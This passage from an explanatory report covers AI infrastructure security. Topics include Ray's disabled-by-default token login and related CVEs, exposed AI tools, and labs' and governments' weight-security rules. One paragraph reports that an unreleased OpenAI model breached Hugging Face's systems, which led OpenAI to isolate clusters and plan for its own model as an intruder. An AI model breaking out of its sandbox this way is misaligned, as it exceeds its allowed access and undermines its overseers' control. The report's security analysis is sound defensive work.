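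The security company VulnCheck registered that default as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, on the day of the release. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck withdrew the entry six days later, on 2 December, at MITRE's request, because it conflicted with the existing entry, CVE-2023-48022, and because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model".

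The overlap alone would have justified the rejection, since both entries describe a Ray cluster that runs code for anyone who can reach it. The other reason has wider consequences, because it lets a vendor's statement of how people should use a product determine whether a dangerous default counts as a vulnerability. Such a rule has some merit, since without one researchers could register every tool that runs its users' code. But many companies learn about risks only from scanners that depend on these lists, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still marks the older entry as "disputed" and notes that users of version 2.52.0 or later can choose to turn on token authentication.

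Ray 2.52.0 also fixed a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which Anyscale did accept as a vulnerability. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers, even with nothing exposed to the internet. Ray tried to reject requests from web pages by checking how the browser identified itself. Saglam explains that a web page could change that identification in Firefox or Safari, but not in Chrome. The attack also needed DNS rebinding, a trick that makes a browser treat the developer's own computer as part of the attacker's website. An attacker could then run commands on the computer of a developer who visited a malicious page or loaded a malicious advertisement.

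This flaw exposed a weakness in Anyscale's 2023 argument, which relied on keeping outsiders off the network, but a browser inside the network routinely loads pages from outsiders. Saglam points out that a token would have stopped the attack because the malicious page could not have read or guessed it. He now recommends using the token alongside network isolation.

CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, nearly nine months after the fix. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. Saglam called the listing accurate. The listing shows that someone had exploited the flaw, but not how often, and it doesn't cover the gap that the ShadowRay attackers used. Updating Ray would have closed the route through the browser, but an agency's Jobs API would still have run code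 for anyone who could reach it over the network, unless the agency also turned on token authentication.

Anyscale began to change the default in October 2026:

| Ray version | Available from | Token login |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | – | Does not exist |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | 26 November 2025 | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | 2 October 2026 | On when a script starts a new cluster on one machine; otherwise generally off unless the operator sets it up |
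| 2.61 | Not yet released on 29 November 2026 | On for every cluster unless the operator turns it off |

The October change mostly protects developers working on a single computer. According to Ray's documentation, if an operator starts the main node of a larger cluster without first creating a token, the operator gets a warning and the cluster runs without a login. The clusters Oligo found were often of this larger kind. According to Ray's development documentation, from version 2.61 the main node will refuse to start unless it has a token or the operator has explicitly disabled the login. On 29 November 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was still 2.60.1.

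Users will also take time to upgrade. pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics from October 2026, lists the eight most downloaded versions of the preceding quarter, which made up just over half of all downloads. All eight are between 2.53 and 2.58, and they include the fix for the browser attack but leave the token off by default. Automated tests account for some downloads, so the figures don't directly measure running clusters, but they suggest that the new default had reached few users by then.

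The token has limits, some of which support Anyscale's old worry about a facade. It never expires. Ray stores it in plain text on each machine and sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Everyone who uses the cluster shares the same token, so an intruder who gets a copy can do whatever legitimate users can. The token does stop a stranger who has only found the dashboard with a scan, which is how both ShadowRay campaigns got in.

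### Other AI tools

People also leave AI tools other than Ray open to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that many programs for managing AI workloads have settings similar to Ray's, though they name none. According to Censys figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive, visible installations of Langflow, a program for building AI agents, rose by 169 percent in nine months. Researchers have found 18 vulnerabilities in Langflow since 2024, and attackers have exploited four of them. Installations of LiteLLM, which connects a company's software to commercial language models, nearly doubled over Censys's observation period. LiteLLM holds the access keys for all those models, and attackers were exploiting a flaw in it that can be exploited without logging in.

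CISA has listed Langflow too. In August 2026 ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that attackers were using a critical flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 that let them run code without logging in.

Exploiting the Langflow and LiteLLM flaws gives an attacker much the same result as exploiting Ray. But those flaws are programming errors, which a developer can correct without changing how people use the product. Ray is unusual in that its maintainer intended the behaviour and defended it for years.

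TorchServe is the closer comparison, because its management interface was also open by default. Meta closed it ten weeks after Oligo reported the problem. Anyscale took almost three years to go from first promising a login to a default that covers only local clusters. Part of the difference is technical. Meta only had to stop one interface from accepting outside connections, which few users needed. Ray's change requires every node and user to have a token before a cluster will work, so it can break systems that work today. Ray's maintainers tell operators to distribute the token before installing 2.61, because nodes without it can't join the cluster.

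## What labs and governments have asked for, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic adopted the first version of its safety policy on 19 September 2023, about two weeks before Oligo announced ShellTorch. OpenAI (2023) issued a statement about frontier risk on 26 October, ahead of a UK summit on AI safety. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI promised to keep investing in protection against hackers and insiders, and wrote that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. Neither company mentions Oligo in its current security policies, and there is no sign that Oligo's findings influenced those policies.

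Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting one file of about a terabyte, which held Claude's weights. He worried less about losing intellectual property than about opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups or states using the model.

In autumn 2023, a White House order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report who held the model weights and what measures protected them. The order didn't require a particular level of protection, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

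### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic has published the most detail. In October 2024 it described its plans for ASL-3, a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Some of the planned measures, such as regular audits of cloud settings and a security review of every infrastructure change, could have caught an exposed Ray dashboard. Anthropic also planned to scan outside software for known flaws, but those scans might have missed the disputed flaw in Ray.

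In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) was more likely to cause that than a theft. Anthropic added that few employees could steal the weights. But one would be enough if that person posted them online, as the leakers of LLaMA and Miqu did.

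Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace.

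Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. That level is meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups. For less dangerous models, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control of third-party applications and software updates. These precautions best match the kind of attackers Oligo saw, although controlling updates wouldn't close an open dashboard.

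Anthropic's own security targets are in a separate roadmap. Anthropic describes them as "public goals" and not commitments, which the blogger thezvi complained about in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the October 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also aims, by January 2027, to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of theft, including by insiders. This would restore some of the protection against insiders that Anthropic dropped from ASL-3.

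OpenAI has said less about whom it expects to stop. In December 2023 it promised security designed to prevent the theft of models that it rated as high or critical risks. In April 2025 it revised that policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which now requires extra protection for "Critical" models during development, against malicious people inside and outside the company. The revision also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

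*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, asked the company to state which attackers it planned to withstand and which it didn't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still doesn't specify this for outside attackers. It describes encryption, multi-person approval for access to weights, staff screening, and limits on what running models can send out. A company could adopt those measures to defend against either criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

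OpenAI strengthened its defences that summer because one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused research-cluster work that let models run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then began requiring stronger isolation for such work, removed "potentially vulnerable shared services", and redesigned its network so that one compromised program wouldn't by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.

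These controls would also limit what a human intruder could do with an open Jobs API. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use, and in August many research programs were still waiting to move to the new environment.

Google DeepMind ties its protections to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind meant these recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

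### Protecting ideas, and the cost of the highest levels

RAND has since extended its framework from weights to know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 20 experts and a review of published work. The paper's references don't include Oligo.

The techniques behind a model are worth stealing because better techniques save a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A thief with the processors and skilled engineers to use a new training method can improve every later model with it, whereas stealing weights yields one working model.

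A method can also leak much more easily than model weights. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call. The output caps that protect a terabyte of weights cannot prevent such a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalization, dividing information so that few employees know all of it.

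The measures at the two lowest levels are ordinary good practice. Those at the two highest would change how a company works, as they include shielded rooms, government-style vetting of staff and restrictions on researchers' travel. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

Anthropic has been testing how very strict security would affect its own work. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices". It had also looked at which systems would take longest to adapt to working without any outside connection. Anthropic focused mostly on measuring how much productivity its researchers would lose, and didn't build matching physical defences. It plans to run some finished models in isolated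 environments soon. Anthropic doesn't call the project SL5, but any developer trying to reach that level would face the same loss of productivity.

Attackers can get into even an isolated network through the people who work in it. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), RAND's Sella Nevo described attackers who drop infected USB sticks in a company's car park and wait for someone to plug one in. He said this had happened several times at American nuclear sites.

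### What governments require

California and the European Union have passed laws that bind the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, but each company chooses its own level of protection. A company must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury.

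That condition leaves a large gap, since a company might never learn what a thief did with its model. Anthropic (2026) dropped the condition in its June 2026 proposal for a US federal law, so any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights would count as an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI published only a summary of its security measures, organized under the code's headings, and the full version may name the attackers it expects.

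Neither law imposes duties on the maintainers of Ray or TorchServe, because both are tools and not models, but a covered developer would have to consider these tools when securing its own systems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating such tools because, once it fully applies, companies that sell software in the EU will have to supply it with secure default settings. However, the act largely exempts open-source software that nobody sells.

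The US federal government has mostly made requests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed working with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and called for security standards for military and intelligence data centres. The plan doesn't bind companies. The defence authorization act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, which would apply only to its contractors.

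The official advice that best fits Oligo's findings is voluntary. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA, with agencies from other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. They recommended that AI products be secure by default, so that users don't have to find and change a dangerous setting. A few days later, Anyscale published its defence of a Jobs API with no login. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and its partners advised organizations that deploy AI to require a login on any interface they expose. An operator who followed that advice would have kept out both groups of ShadowRay attackers.

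### How far the rules fit the victims

The victims Oligo described were start-ups, universities and ordinary companies, and the laws on frontier AI cover almost none of them. An Nvidia A100 processor running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about 22 million hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. At the $3 to $4 an hour that Oligo quotes, that would cost between $67 million and $89 million. The 1,000-node cluster that Oligo found in 2025 cost at most about $4 million a year, so its owner would have needed at least 16 years to spend $67 million.

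The federal law proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have a similar reach. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. These developers would have to secure their "whole development environment", including training infrastructure. That would protect computing power better than a rule about weights alone, but only at a handful of companies.

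Oligo's findings arguably matter little to frontier developers. The attackers found their victims by scanning the internet, and a scan can't find a dashboard on a private network with a working firewall. A frontier developer only needs to avoid exposing the port, and it has a security team to check. It doesn't need the isolated network that Anthropic doubted was feasible.

Frontier developers use much of the same software as everyone else. Anyscale names OpenAI among Ray's users, and the insecure TorchServe defaults were in packages from Amazon and Google, which also supply computing power to other AI companies. A private network doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside, and Ray's Jobs API would run that attacker's code. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 show that this problem is real. OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers in the field, but its research clusters still had shared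 services that it considered potentially vulnerable, and it had to plan for its own model as an intruder.

People can also gain unauthorized access to a lab's models through its suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key to Anthropic's models in 2026. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. They took no weights and didn't get into Anthropic's core networks, but Anthropic learned of the problem only from an outside tip.

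The findings therefore provide little evidence about whether an outsider could break directly into a frontier developer's cluster, and more about what an intruder could do there after getting in some other way.

### Distillation and the costs of secrecy

Some critics doubt that protecting weights deserves so much of the effort. A rival can gain much of a model's ability without a break-in by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made similar accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek.

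Anthropic's policy on distillation has shifted. In October 2024 the company dropped a commitment to guard against it at its lower security standard, because the models covered weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted developers to have an official channel for reporting distillation to the government. According to *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), one illicit distillation case involved Anthropic's most powerful class of models.

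Distillation and theft give a rival different things. To distill a model, a rival must pay for training and send the model a great many queries, and the developer can watch for these and close the accounts. A rival that steals the weights gets the complete model at once, can remove its safeguards, and can use it where nobody is watching. Distillation is a serious reason not to spend everything on protecting weights if a government mainly wants to preserve a commercial lead, but theft is still the worse outcome if the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it.

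Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that security a state could eventually defeat is still useful if it delays the theft of a model by some months, because the developer may have a better one by then. Distillation shortens the developer's lead but doesn't remove the value of the delay.

The other common objection is that secrecy harms research. In a Stanford policy brief quoted by VentureBeat in late 2023, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others argued that openly available weights reduce market concentration and make models easier to scrutinize. They found little evidence that open models added much risk. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, said that software usually becomes secure by being open, since anyone can look for its flaws.

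Heather Frase of Georgetown University replied in the same article that weights differ from ordinary open-source software in who gets hurt. A flaw in a program mostly harms the people who installed it, while misuse of a model, such as making deepfakes for a scam, harms people who never chose to use it. Clinton agreed that the open models of the time weren't the main danger, and concluded that governments should regulate frontier models first. Protecting a few unreleased models doesn't rule out publishing many others.

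Secrecy can reduce scrutiny even inside a company. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy of its risk reports. In July 2026 it reduced this to at least 200 employees, partly because some of the information was so sensitive. The others still get a version with few redactions, but fewer people can now check the company's reasoning in full. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to decide which ideas companies should keep secret, but suggest that a company could protect its weights more strictly than its methods.

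### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Installing updates promptly helps only if someone has written them. In 2023 Clinton told VentureBeat that attackers would soon find flaws much more easily, and that within a year or two companies would have to patch every day instead of on a regular "Patch Tuesday". AI has since made finding flaws much faster. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

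Repairs haven't kept up with the flaws AI is finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported on a review by VulnCheck, the company that had tried to register Ray's missing login as a vulnerability. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and that were still open. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and they have to check each report before fixing anything.

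Most of these flaws may never hurt anyone. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of all recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck figures that the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026. That share has stayed steady, but the total more than doubled in a year, so attackers are exploiting many more flaws.

Anthropic wants governments to help harden the software the internet runs on. That would only partly help with the programs Oligo examined, because nobody maintains TorchServe any more and Ray's open Jobs API was not a coding error. Closing their network ports to outsiders protects both programs, including against flaws nobody has found yet.
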